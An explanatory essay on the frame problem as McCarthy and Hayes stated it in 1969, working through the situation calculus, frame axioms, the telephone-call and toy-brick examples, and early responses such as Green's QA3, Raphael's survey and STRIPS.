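# The frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes first stated it in 1969

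## The 1969 paper and the situation calculus

The frame problem is a difficulty that arises when a computer program reasons about actions in formal logic. A programmer can write down what each action changes, for example that painting a block changes its colour and pushing it changes its position. Those statements don't imply anything about what the actions leave unchanged, so a program with no other information cannot conclude that a block is still in the same place after being painted. The programmer has to add that as well, and the additions multiply with every action and every changeable fact. The name comes from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. Philosophers of mind later gave the term a much wider sense, concerning how anyone tells what is relevant to a decision, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's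 entry *The Frame Problem* traces it to a narrow technical problem in logic-based artificial intelligence.

McCarthy was one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, records that McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organised the artificial intelligence project at MIT in the late 1950s, and that McCarthy started another at Stanford in 1962. Hayes, a young British researcher, later wrote some of the first replies to the problem he had helped to name. Their paper was the last chapter of Meltzer and Michie's *Machine Intelligence 4* (1969), the proceedings of a workshop at Edinburgh the year before. Very few of the paper's forty pages are about the frame problem.

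McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a certain strategy will achieve its goal, and most of the paper is about this more ambitious project. They needed formal versions of everyday notions such as causation, ability, and knowledge. The first part of the paper is philosophical, the second sets out the formalism, the third lists open problems, and the fourth reviews work by philosophical logicians. They raise the frame problem among the open problems, prompted by an example about looking up a telephone number.

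### From the Advice Taker to 1969

The project was by then more than ten years old. McCarthy had proposed a program called the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), which he presented at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in England. Users would improve the program by telling it things in declarative sentences, without needing to know how it worked inside. McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

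His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Some of the sixteen premises are particular facts: the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. Others are general rules, for instance that one can drive from one place to another in a drivable area if the car is at the starting place and one is in it. The program was to deduce from these that walking to the car and then driving would bring the man to the airport. Finally, it was to deduce a sentence that amounts to an order to walk from the desk to the car, and deducing that sentence would set off the action.

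The formulas *at(I, desk)* and *at(I, airport)* describe the same man at different moments, and neither includes anything to mark the moment. McCarthy mentioned situations when he explained his symbols in English, but his notation had no symbol for them.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, disliked the paper and assigned it to a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In the *Discussion of the Paper*, he complained that the example left out time, and he doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into those that bear on a given problem and those that do not. Philosophers later discussed a similar doubt under the name "frame problem". McCarthy and Hayes took up a different remark in 1969. Bar-Hillel had said in passing that the paper rested on philosophical, or "pseudo-philosophical", assumptions, which he did not have time to go into. McCarthy agreed at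 the time that the assumptions were philosophical and unstated, and replied that anyone who programs a computer to learn from experience builds a sort of epistemology into it.

McCarthy and Hayes describe their paper as in part an answer to that remark. They explicitly assume that the physical world exists and already contains some intelligent machines, called people, and that common sense and science are both approximately right about this world. They also hold that a theory of knowledge should be rejected if it is too vague to guide the writing of a program, even in principle. They observe that philosophers have not agreed in 2,500 years, but that merely deciding to write such a program settles enough questions to make most of philosophy irrelevant.

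Between the two papers, McCarthy wrote a memo, *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963). It closed the gap in the Advice Taker's notation by giving facts an extra argument, the situation in which they hold. McCarthy compared a situation to a point in the phase space of physics, which represents one complete state of a system. He borrowed the word "fluent" from Newton for a quantity that varies from situation to situation. Akman (1995), reviewing McCarthy's collected papers in *Formalizing Common Sense* (V. Lifschitz, ed.), takes the memo to be the answer to Bar-Hillel, though the memo never mentions him.

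The memo's main example is a monkey in a room with a box and a bunch of bananas that hangs too high to reach. From seven statements about the room and some general axioms about causing and being able, McCarthy proved that the monkey can get the bananas by pushing the box under them, climbing it and reaching. One of the seven statements is, in effect, that if a thing is at a place and someone climbs it, then the climber will be on the thing *and the thing will be at that place*. The last clause describes something that climbing doesn't change. McCarthy needed it because the monkey can reach the bananas only if the box is still under them after the climb, and no other premise implied that it would be. So he was already writing down what an action leaves unchanged six years before he and Hayes named the frame problem.

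### Knowing enough and being clever enough

McCarthy and Hayes call an entity intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when it needs to, and can act on its goals as far as its body permits. They divide intelligence into two parts. The *epistemological* part is the representation of the world in a form that lets solutions to problems follow from the facts expressed in it. The *heuristic* part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. They thought nearly everyone in the field had been working on the heuristic part, and their paper is entirely about the epistemological part.

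The division matters for the frame problem because a proposed solution can fail in two ways. Its axioms may be too weak to yield the right conclusion, or they may yield it only after a search that no computer could finish. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) offered a test for telling these failures apart, using an imagined robot that adds to its store of sentences only what follows from sentences already there, and that acts whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears. If no program, however fast, could reach the goal by the deductions that the theory allows, the theory is epistemologically inadequate. If some program could, but none running at a reasonable speed, the theory is heuristically inadequate.

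In 1969 the two authors had a looser scheme with three kinds of adequacy:

- A representation is *metaphysically* adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. A collection of particles with forces between them is one example, a giant quantum-mechanical wave function another.
- It is *epistemologically* adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. Neither particles nor wave functions are any use for expressing that John is at home or that dogs chase cats.
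- It is *heuristically* adequate if the language can express the reasoning that goes on while someone solves a problem. McCarthy and Hayes put this one forward tentatively and did little with it.

A gas illustrates the first two standards. Physicists derive its properties by treating it as a vast number of moving particles, but nobody measures the position of a single molecule. People know a particular sample's pressure and temperature instead. Ordinary language mostly meets the second standard, but people cannot put into words how they recognise a face.

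To keep cleverness out of the discussion, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", after the state whose unofficial motto is "Show me". It does not look for strategies or for proofs. A human experimenter presents a proof step by step and the program checks each step; if the proof establishes that the program ought to do something, the program does it. Everything then depends on whether the axioms are good enough for a proof to exist. (Cordell Green's planner, from the same year, did search for proofs.)

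The philosophical part also contains an account of the word "can". McCarthy and Hayes picture the world as a set of boxes, each a simple machine with a finite number of states, joined by lines that carry signals. A box *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals on its outgoing lines would lead to that result, regardless of which signals it actually sends. In their example, the first box is bound to send a 2, which puts the second box into state 2, and the second box never passes through state 1. The second box would have gone into state 1 if the first had sent a 1, so the first box can put it there, although it never will. In this sense a deterministic machine may have real alternatives to choose among. McCarthy still thought the idea correct in 1977 but judged it only metaphysically adequate, because it cannot express what people actually know about one another's abilities.

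McCarthy and Hayes noted that one could get artificial intelligence without solving any of these problems by simulating natural selection, letting programs mutate in a demanding environment until intelligent ones appeared. The method had not had substantial success, but they conceded that it might. They called it dangerous because a program might get out of control if its designer did not understand its intelligence.

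### Situations and fluents

The second part of the paper introduces the notation now known as the situation calculus. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one completely, and McCarthy and Hayes don't try. A program has only some facts about a situation, and it deduces others from these. Situations need not be actual. Suppose Mr. Smith has an offer of $250 for his car and is not going to take it. Much is undetermined about the hypothetical situation in which he has sold the car, such as his mood or how soon he gets back to the office, but he knows enough about it to decide against the sale.

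A *fluent* is a function of situations: put in a situation and a value comes out. For a fluent such as "it is raining in Edinburgh" the value is true or false. The paper writes

```
raining(x, s)
```

for "it is raining at place x in situation s", and

```
at(p, x, s)
```

for "person p is at place x in situation s". Joined by the sign ∧, which means "and", the two formulas assert that p is at a place where it is raining. Other fluents have values of a different kind. The value of *time(s)* is a number, the time at which s occurs. McCarthy and Hayes made time depend on the situation, and not the other way round, because two situations may share a time. If a man at a junction can turn left or right, the situation after a left turn and the situation after a right turn may both belong to five past nine, and a program that is choosing between the turns has to consider both.

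### Actions and the safe

Causal laws in the 1963 memo had the form "this situation will lead, sooner or later, to one in which such-and-such is true". The 1969 paper keeps a device of that sort, which serves for statements like "a person who is out in the rain will get wet". But it gives no name to the later situation, and so it is awkward for planning, where the second action has to start from wherever the first one ended. The most important novelty of 1969 is a function that supplies the name:

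```
result(p, σ, s)
```

*result(p, σ, s)* stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ, starting in situation s. Later authors usually leave out the person and write *result(a, s)*.

With it McCarthy and Hayes write a law about opening safes. With its variables spelled out as words, it reads:

```
has(person, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) ∧ at(person, safe, s)
      → open(safe, result(person, opens(safe, key), s))
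```

The arrow means "if … then". In English, if a person in situation s is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when the person opens it with the key. The law holds for every person, key, safe and situation. The term *opens(safe, key)* names an action, while *open(safe, …)* is a fluent, something true or false of a safe in a situation. The term *fits(key, safe)* does not include a situation, so the formalism treats the fit between a key and a safe as permanent.

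A formula like this, which states an action's conditions and effects, is an *effect axiom*. The conditions in front of the arrow all describe the situation before the action, and the conclusion describes the situation after it.

Using *result* repeatedly gives plans with several steps. Let S0 be the monkey's starting situation. Then S1 is the result of moving the box in S0, S2 is the result of climbing the box in S1, and S3 is the result of reaching for the bananas in S2. Proving that the plan works means proving *has(Monkey, Bananas, S3)*. McCarthy and Hayes wrote such strategies in the style of the programming language ALGOL and allowed them to contain tests and loops. They counted this as an advance over the 1963 memo, along with strategies in which the agent has to find something out along the way.

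### What follows from axioms

The language of the paper is essentially first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some". The names, predicates and function symbols in a formula get their meaning from an *interpretation*, which fixes which things the formulas are about, which thing each name stands for, which things each predicate is true of, and what value each function gives. An interpretation that makes all of a set of axioms true is a *model* of those axioms. A conclusion is a *logical consequence* of the axioms if it is true in every model of them. McCarthy and Hayes define what has to be proved in these terms. For a given strategy and goal, they construct a sentence that is true in every model of the axioms if and only if the strategy achieves the goal.

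In the safe example, suppose Ann is at the safe in situation S0, she has key K, and K fits. Let S1 be the situation after she opens the safe. From these premises and the effect axiom, it follows that the safe is open in S1, because every interpretation that makes them all true also makes that conclusion true.

The premises don't entail that Ann still has the key in S1, though any person would say that she does. All of them are true in one interpretation where she has the key and in another where it has vanished from her hand, so neither "Ann has the key in S1" nor its denial follows. The same is true of whether she is still standing at the safe. If her plan was to open the safe, take something out and lock it again with the same key, there is no proof that the last step will succeed, and the Missouri program would rightly not accept that it will.

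First-order axioms cannot express the general rule that might seem to repair this, namely that everything stays the same unless the premises imply that it has changed. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, because any interpretation that makes the larger set true also makes the smaller set true, and therefore the conclusion too. This is the *extension property*, which McCarthy in 1977 called monotonicity, the name it has kept. The general rule would violate this property, since Ann could use it to conclude that she still has the key, but would have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that keys of this make snap off in the lock.

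The same property applies to the effect axiom. Suppose the lock is jammed in S0. Adding that fact to the premises does not remove the conclusion "the safe is open in S1". If we also add that a jammed safe does not open, the premises contradict one another, because they now imply both that the safe is open in S1 and that it is not. To allow for jammed locks, someone has to rewrite the axiom, adding "the lock is not jammed" as another condition before the arrow.

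## How McCarthy and Hayes stated the problem

McCarthy and Hayes raised the frame problem in their 1969 paper while trying to express a different point, that people often cannot carry out a plan because they don't know enough. Anyone who dials a safe's combination will open it, but most people don't know the combination. So McCarthy and Hayes introduced a term for a person's *idea of* the combination, which may be right or wrong. A person knows the combination if that idea equals the real one. They then tried the same method on the example of someone looking up a telephone number and dialing it.

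### The telephone call

Let p be the caller and q the person he wants to reach. He looks up q's number in the phone book, and then he dials whatever he now takes the number to be. S0 is the situation at the start, S1 the situation after the lookup, and S2 the situation after the dialling. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that p and q are in conversation in S2, and they wrote down seven premises that seemed to be enough:

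1. p has the phone book in S0.
2. The phone book lists q in S0.
3. If someone has the phone book and it lists a certain person, then after looking that person up he has the right idea of the number.
4. If a person is at home, and someone who has a telephone dials that person's number, then the two are in conversation afterwards.
5. q is at home in S0.
6. The object named Telephone is a telephone.
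7. p has Telephone in S0.

The third and fourth are general laws, which hold for all people and situations. With the variables spelled out as words, they read:

```
3.  has(caller, Phone-book, s) ∧ listed(other, Phone-book, s)
      → idea-of-phone-number(caller, other,
            result(caller, lookup(other, Phone-book), s))
        = phone-number(other)

4.  at(other, home(other), s) ∧ has(caller, thing, s) ∧ telephone(thing)
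      → in-conversation(caller, other,
            result(caller, dial(phone-number(other)), s))
```

Premises 1 and 2 meet the conditions of premise 3 in S0, so in S1 p's idea of q's number is q's actual number. The notation lets us replace any term by an equal one, so dialling p's idea of the number is the same as dialling the number itself. The remaining step in the proof is to apply premise 4 to S1, which requires that q be at home and p have a telephone in S1. Premise 6 does not mention a situation, so Telephone is still a telephone in S1. But premises 5 and 7 are about S0, and none of the seven premises connects them with S1.

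The conclusion does not follow from the premises, so no proof can establish it. In one interpretation, p has the telephone in S0, but it has vanished by S1, p has no other, and p is not in conversation with anybody in S2. Premises 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 are true, since the telephone vanishes after S0. Premise 3 is true because p did learn the number. Premise 4 is true because it applies only to situations in which the person dialling has a telephone, and p has none in S1. (Premise 4 does imply that dialling the right number in S0 would have reached q, but the interpretation can allow that.) In another interpretation, p keeps the telephone, but q leaves the house while p is turning the pages.

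McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by making premise 3 longer. With s′ as an abbreviation for the situation after the lookup, the new version amounts to this:

```
has(caller, Phone-book, s) ∧ listed(other, Phone-book, s)
  ∧ at(other, place, s) ∧ has(caller, thing, s)
      → idea-of-phone-number(caller, other, s′) = phone-number(other)
        ∧ at(other, place, s′) ∧ has(caller, thing, s′)
```

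So after the lookup, q is still wherever q was before, and p still has whatever he had. If we take the place to be q's home and the thing to be the telephone, we get the two missing facts, and the conclusion follows from premise 4. "This works", McCarthy and Hayes wrote, but they called the additions about what remains unchanged "quite ad hoc".

McCarthy and Hayes had added only the two facts that this particular proof lacked. Suppose that p wants to ring a second person, r, after talking to q. The longer premise covers only the whereabouts of the person whose number p looks up, so it does not imply that r stays at home while p looks up q's number. Nor does any premise imply that p still has the phone book after dialling. The second call therefore needs further premises, and so would a third step of another kind.

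### Counting the conditions

McCarthy and Hayes came back to the difficulty a few pages later, in a section of about a page headed "The Frame Problem". They wrote that for n actions and m fluents "we might have to write down mn such conditions". These conditions are now usually called *frame axioms*, including in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A small example shows this growth. Suppose that p can look up q's number, dial, hang up, switch on a lamp and open a window. Suppose also that there are eight fluents: what p thinks the number is, whether the two are in conversation, whether the lamp is on, whether the window is open, whether p has the telephone, whether p has the phone book, whether q is at home, and whether the book lists q. Each action changes exactly one fluent, so five effect axioms cover the changes. In the other 35 of the 40 action-fluent pairs, the action leaves the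 fluent unchanged. Each of these pairs needs a frame axiom, such as the axiom that switching on the lamp does not make q leave home. Twenty of the 35 involve the last four fluents, which none of the five actions changes.

| Actions | Fluents | Pairs | Effect axioms | Frame axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| 10 | 16 | 160 | 10 | 150 |
| 20 | 32 | 640 | 20 | 620 |

Doubling both numbers doubles the effect axioms but more than quadruples the frame axioms. Adding one action to the first row requires one more effect axiom and seven more frame axioms.

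The figure mn is an upper limit, reached only if no action ever changes anything, which is why the Stanford entry has "almost" MN. The real number may be a good deal lower, as McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged by writing "might". A particular plan needs only the frame axioms that its later steps depend on, and the telephone call needed two. Some facts also follow from others. The 1969 paper contains a law that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z, so if a cup stays in a box and the box stays in the kitchen, nobody has to add that the cup stays in the kitchen.

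Sometimes an action changes a fluent for one object and not for the rest, and then the same pair needs both kinds of axiom. McCarthy gave an example with toy blocks in *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), a set of working notes:

```
z ≠ x → [ on(z, w, result(move(x, y), s)) ≡ on(z, w, s) ]

color(u, result(move(x, y), s)) = color(u, s)
```

The sign ≡ means "if and only if". Moving block x onto y changes what x is on, but every other block stays on whatever it was on before. The second axiom has no exception because moving a block never changes the colour of anything. Because the axioms use variables for the blocks, two axioms are enough for any number of blocks. But someone who adds an action such as painting, or a property such as weight, still has to consider each new pair of action and property.

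The theory yields the right conclusions when it includes all its frame axioms. In the 1980 notes, however, McCarthy objected that it is neither feasible nor plausible for every description of an event to list everything the event leaves unchanged. People who describe an event in English mention what changed, and their listeners assume that everything else stayed the same.

### Attaching fluents to a frame

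McCarthy and Hayes saw "two ways out" and mentioned a third near the end of the paper. In the first, whoever writes a theory declares that certain fluents belong to a *frame*, then describes each action by listing the fluents it changes. The program treats all the other fluents in the frame as unchanged. The paper uses the word "frame" only in this sense.

The idea came from McCarthy's work on proving that programs are correct. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a conference paper of 1962 that he reissued in 1996, McCarthy defined the *state vector* of a program as the current assignment of values to all its variables. Two functions operate on it. The first, c(u, ξ), gives the value of the variable u in the state ξ. The second, a(v, α, ξ), gives the new state that results from ξ when v receives the value α and nothing else changes. One axiom, with two cases, connects them:

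```
c(u, a(v, α, ξ))  =  α           if u = v
                  =  c(u, ξ)     if u ≠ v
```

After assigning a new value α to v, the value of u is α if u and v are the same variable. Otherwise, the value of u is unchanged.

A short program for square roots, which McCarthy (1964), in *A Formal Description of a Subset of ALGOL*, used as an example, contains the line

```
error := root × root − x
```

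where the sign := means "now has the value". If x is 2 and root is 1.5, then error becomes 0.25. What is root afterwards? The variables *root* and *error* are different, so the axiom gives the old value, 1.5. It would give the old value of every other variable too, however many there were. Nobody who writes programs in ALGOL has to add that an assignment to *error* leaves *root* alone.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed to treat actions in the same way. If p goes from x to y, the action becomes an assignment to one component of the situation:

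```
location(p) := tryfor(y, x)
```

McCarthy and Hayes could have written *location(p) := y*, but a person may be unable to get to y, and then nobody could execute that assignment. The function *tryfor* handles this by returning y if p can get there and x, his starting place, if something blocks his way. To prove that a plan works, one has to prove that *tryfor(y, x)* equals y at that step. The general axiom about assignments then implies that p's walk leaves the lamp on.

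In the example with five actions and eight fluents, five assignments and one axiom would replace five effect axioms and 35 frame axioms. This saving depends on the program being able to determine that two names stand for different variables. An ALGOL compiler does this by comparing the spellings. In first-order logic, two names may stand for the same thing unless a premise rules it out, so the premises would have to cover all 28 pairs of names for the eight fluents.

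A greater obstacle is that the components of a situation, unlike variables, can depend on one another. If p carries the telephone into the next room, assigning a new value to p's location does not change the telephone's location. McCarthy and Hayes noticed that components which change separately in some circumstances depend on one another in others. They suggested that ALGOL's block structure, which groups statements and variables into nested units, might help, but they did not develop the approach further.

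McCarthy returned to the obstacle in 1980. If the frame contains *on*, for one block directly on another, it should not also contain *above*, because moving a block changes both. One can make *on* primary and derive *above* from it, but he doubted that everyday knowledge divides so neatly into primary and derived facts. For example, if Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, his car may or may not have gone too, depending on whether he was moving house or taking a trip.

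### What can spoil a call

The second way out comes from a section of the 1969 paper that deals with a different difficulty. Premises 3 and 4 are not actually true. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could spoil the call:

- the page with q's number may be missing;
- p may be blind;
- someone may have inked out the number;
- the telephone company may have printed it wrongly;
- q may have got the telephone only recently;
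- the phone system may be out of order;
- q may suddenly be incapacitated.

One could add a condition to the premises for each of these, but anybody can always think of more. McCarthy later called this the *qualification problem*. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river in a rowboat, which works only if the oars and rowlocks are there, are unbroken and fit each other, and if other requirements are met, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

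The frame problem is easy to confuse with the qualification problem, because both make a theory of action grow. The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action succeeds, which belong before the arrow of an effect axiom. The frame problem concerns what the action leaves unchanged. If the frame axioms are missing, we cannot prove that p still has his telephone, though he does, whereas if the qualifications are missing, we can prove something false, such as that p reaches q on a day when the exchange has burnt down. The number of frame axioms is also fixed once the actions and fluents are chosen, so a patient author could write out all 35, but nobody can finish the list of things that might go wrong.

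Frame axioms also have exceptions. For example, someone may snatch the telephone while p is reading. In his 1980 notes, McCarthy wondered whether the frame problem was merely part of the qualification problem, "the left ear of the elephant". He reported that Hayes thought the frame problem was separate and easier.

For the seven mishaps McCarthy and Hayes proposed three new operators, *normally*, *consistent* and *probably*. The program keeps a list of sentences and may add to it by fixed rules. It may add any logical consequence of what is already there. If a sentence Φ does not contradict the list, it may add *consistent(Φ)*. The central rule is then

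```
normally(Φ), consistent(Φ) ⊢ probably(Φ)
```

where the sign ⊢ means that one may deduce the sentence on its right from those on its left. Two more rules complete the set: whatever is on the list is also probable, and whatever follows from probable sentences is itself probable. None of this involves numbers. McCarthy and Hayes had no objection to statements about the probability of events, but they argued against attaching a probability to every sentence, since people do not ordinarily have the information to supply the figures.

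McCarthy and Hayes replaced premise 4 with the sentence that if q is at home, then *normally* p and q are in conversation after p dials q's number. If nothing in the list contradicts p and q being in conversation, the program may conclude that they probably will be. If the list also contains the sentences that the phone system is "kaput" and that nobody gets through when it is, the conversation is inconsistent with the list, and the program can't draw that conclusion. The added sentences block a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic because of the extension property.

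The scheme is unfinished in two ways. First, no mechanical procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is consistent with a list of others. McCarthy and Hayes knew this and suggested settling for what some particular proof procedure could show. Second, the scheme never removes sentences from the list. If the news about the phone system arrives after "probably in conversation" has been added, "probably not in conversation" is added too, and the two together imply that a contradiction is probable. McCarthy and Hayes expected this and thought it should prompt a search for the source of the contradiction.

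On the frame problem itself they added only that many of its cases "might be handled in a similar way", without an example. One might write, for any action σ that p performs,

```
at(q, y, s) → normally(at(q, y, result(p, σ, s)))
```

so that people normally stay where they are. That would take one sentence for each fluent, eight in our example, in place of a frame axiom for each pair. From it the program could conclude that q is probably still at home after the lookup. But the sentence about dialling has a "normally" of its own, so the two steps together yield only that p and q will *probably probably* be in conversation, and none of the rules removes the extra "probably". McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless", especially as they stood. Non-monotonic logics later took up the same aim with better-developed rules.

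### Carrying everything over

The third possible solution takes up one paragraph in the survey of philosophical logic at the end of the paper. In 1964, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had published a theory of hypothetical reasoning, about how to reason from a supposition that conflicts with one's beliefs. McCarthy and Hayes suggested assuming, as a rule of procedure or perhaps of inference, that every true-or-false fluent that held before an action still holds after it. This assumption will often contradict the action's effects. Rescher's method would then restore consistency by removing the sentences which say that the fluents changed by the action still hold.

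For instance, when Ann opens the safe, "the safe is closed" carries over from the earlier situation and contradicts "the safe is open", which follows from the effect axiom. Dropping the older sentence removes the contradiction, and the sentences about her key and her position carry over without any frame axioms.

In other cases, consistency can be restored by giving up any one of several sentences. Suppose a cup is in a box in the kitchen, and someone moves the box to the hall. "The cup is in the box" and "the cup is in the kitchen" both carry over, but they cannot both be true now that the box is in the hall. The obvious answer is that the cup moved with the box. But it is also logically consistent that the cup fell out and is still in the kitchen, so the method needs a ranking of which sentences to give up first. McCarthy and Hayes did not propose one, and wrote that they had not investigated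 the approach in detail.

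## The first responses, 1969 to 1972

McCarthy and Hayes left three sketches but no working method. Over the next three years, researchers took the problem in two directions. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was separate from McCarthy's laboratory at the university, stopped proving that facts persist and had its program edit a list of facts instead. Hayes and the Swedish computer scientist Erik Sandewall kept using logic for all the reasoning and looked for new rules of inference that would carry facts from one situation to the next. Hayes compared several proposals in *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which he circulated in 1971 and published in 1973. His example, a set of toy bricks, is small enough to work through by hand.

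### Toy bricks

Suppose there are three bricks on a table. A is on B, and B and C are on the table itself. The only action is *move(x, y)*, which puts brick x on y. There are three relations: *on* means that one thing rests directly on another, *above* means that it is somewhere higher in the same tower, and *free* means that a brick has nothing on it. The last two can be defined in terms of the first, where ∃z means "there is a z such that" and ¬ means "not":

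```
above(x, y, s) ≡ on(x, y, s) ∨ ∃z [ on(x, z, s) ∧ above(z, y, s) ]

free(x, s)     ≡ ¬∃z on(z, x, s)
```

Every brick rests directly on exactly one thing. A brick can move only if it is free and its destination is another free brick or the table, which always has room. Under those conditions, with s′ as an abbreviation for *result(move(x, y), s)*, one effect axiom and three frame axioms describe a move:

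```
effect:           on(x, y, s′)

frame (on):       w ≠ x ∧ on(w, z, s)     →  on(w, z, s′)
frame (above):    w ≠ x ∧ above(w, z, s)  →  above(w, z, s′)
frame (free):     w ≠ y ∧ free(w, s)      →  free(w, s′)
```

A programmer needs to write only the frame axiom for *on*, because the other two follow from it. For *above*, if w is above z before the move, then a chain of bricks leads down from w to z, each resting on the next. The moving brick x has nothing on it, so it is not in the chain below w, and the axiom for *on* preserves every link. Proving this for towers of every height requires mathematical induction. For *free*, suppose that w was free before the move and is not the destination, but that some brick u is on it afterwards. This u cannot be x, which is now on y and cannot rest on two things. So u did not move, and by the axiom for *on* it still rests on whatever it rested on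 before. Then u was already on w before the move, which contradicts the assumption that w was free.

The saving depends on the definitions. If the bricks also have colours, facts about *on* don't imply that a red brick stays red, so colour needs its own frame axiom.

### Shakey and the cost of proving that nothing happened

SRI met the frame problem in practice because it was building a robot, Shakey. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes Shakey as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. It pushed boxes around a few rooms, and it got its name because its camera shook when the robot moved.

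Shakey's first planner was QA3, a theorem prover by Cordell Green. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) used McCarthy and Hayes's notation to turn planning into proof. To get brick A onto brick C, one asks QA3 to prove that there is a situation in which A is on C. QA3 records which situation the proof is about, and each use of an effect axiom adds an action to that record. When the proof is finished, the record is the plan, which in this case is *result(move(A, C), S0)*.

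QA3 has to prove any fact it uses about a situation. Suppose a plan makes four moves, none involving B, and then requires B to be on the table. The premises include B's position in S0, but QA3 has to apply the frame axiom for *on* once for each move to derive B's position at the end. It has to do the same for every other fact that the plan depends on, and it does some of this work for plans that it later abandons. Green warned that with many such facts the prover "will take a long time to find the solution", and he identified this as the frame problem. One of his axioms, about a robot that asks someone the way, includes a clause specifying that asking leaves the robot where it was.

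Green could avoid frame axioms in a puzzle small enough for one formula to describe completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Green wrote *ON(x, y, z, s)* for the stacks on all three pegs at once. An axiom for moving a disc from the first peg to the second repeats the third stack, so no frame axiom is needed to carry it over. QA3 easily solved the three-disc version from 13 axioms, generating 98 formulas and keeping 25. A robot's world contains far too many separate facts to describe in one formula.

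In May 1970, in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) complained that Green's approach had to re-establish every unchanged fact, relevant or not, after every action. In SRI's final report that November, *Research and Applications*, Raphael (1970) judged from experience that planning with QA3 had become "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations", and that the major difficulty was the frame problem. Raphael also noted in May that QA3's speed depended heavily on which predicates the programmer chose, and in November that QA3 did not distinguish between making a plan and carrying it out.

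### Raphael's survey

Between those two documents, Bertram Raphael, who led the project, presented a survey of possible remedies at a summer meeting in Italy. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, offered no solution and invited readers to suggest improvements. He approached the problem as an engineer and wanted a method that would run in a reasonable time.

His example has a robot at one position and two boxes, one on top of the other, at a second position. He considered two simple ways to keep the list of facts up to date and showed that both fail. A program might compare the goal with its current list and change only the facts that differ. If the goal is for the robot to be at C, it changes the robot's position. But if the robot got to C by pushing a box, the box has moved too. Alternatively, the programmer might list the facts that each action changes. Pushing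 the lower box changes that box's position, but the program may also have deduced and stored the fact that the upper box is in the same place. That stored fact is now false, but it is not on the list. The bricks raise the same difficulty, because moving A off B makes *above(A, B)* false as well as *on(A, B)*.

Raphael compared four designs in detail:

- **Complete descriptions.** The program stores every fact about every situation it considers. With 1,000 facts, six plausible actions in each situation and plans of four steps, Raphael estimated about 1,000 situations, which comes to a million stored facts. If each action changes only three facts, it is far cheaper to store the changes, but then the program needs some way to work out which of the original facts still hold. Raphael included this design only as a straw man.
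- **Situations as arguments.** This is Green's method. Raphael called it "beautifully elegant for toy problems", but both the writing of axioms and the search for proofs grow explosively with the size of the problem.
- **The world predicate.** Richard Waldinger, also at SRI, proposed to put all the facts about a situation into one set and to describe the whole set with a single predicate P.
- **Contexts.** Raphael's own proposal removes situations from the formulas. A *context* is the set of all situations in which a given formula is true. Each action has preconditions and results, and the programmer marks some preconditions as *transient*. Applying the action removes the transient ones and adds the results.

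For the bricks, leaving out the conditions about which of them are free, Waldinger's method needs one axiom:

```
P({on(x, z), w̄}, s)  →  P({on(x, y), w̄}, result(move(x, y), s))
```

The symbol w̄ stands for all the other members of the set, and the axiom copies them across unchanged. This removes the need for frame axioms and keeps the whole plan inside logic. But the prover has to match sets of unknown size, which is hard. It can also no longer reason directly from the facts in the set, because they are now data rather than axioms. Derived facts can also become false without being removed. If *above(A, B)* is in the set, the axiom copies it across with everything else, even when A is no longer above B.

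Raphael thought the practicality of the world predicate was "open to serious question". He considered his own contexts reasonably promising because the bookkeeping was complicated but manageable. He also mentioned unfinished work by others, including Sandewall, who was then at Stanford extending some of McCarthy's ideas about causality. Raphael expected those ideas to work better for inevitable sequences, such as rain making things wet, than for a robot's choice between actions.

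### Editing a world model

The program SRI went on to build most resembled Raphael's contexts. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) kept first-order logic for describing a single situation but took actions out of logic altogether. STRIPS stores a *world model*, a list of formulas about the current state. Each action, called an operator, has a precondition, a *delete list* of formulas that may stop being true, and an *add list* of formulas that become true. Formulas that are not on the delete list stay in the world model.

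For a brick that moves from one brick to another, the description might be:

```
move(x, z, y):   brick x goes from z to y

precondition:    on(x, z) ∧ free(x) ∧ free(y)
delete list:     on(x, z), free(y)
add list:        on(x, y), free(z)
```

When A moves from B to C, STRIPS deletes *on(A, B)* and *free(C)* from the model and adds *on(A, C)* and *free(B)*. Moves to or from the table need slightly different deletions and additions, because the table always has room. The formulas *on(B, Table)*, *on(C, Table)* and *free(A)* stay in the model because nothing has removed them. STRIPS does no reasoning about them, whereas QA3 would have needed a proof for each one it used.

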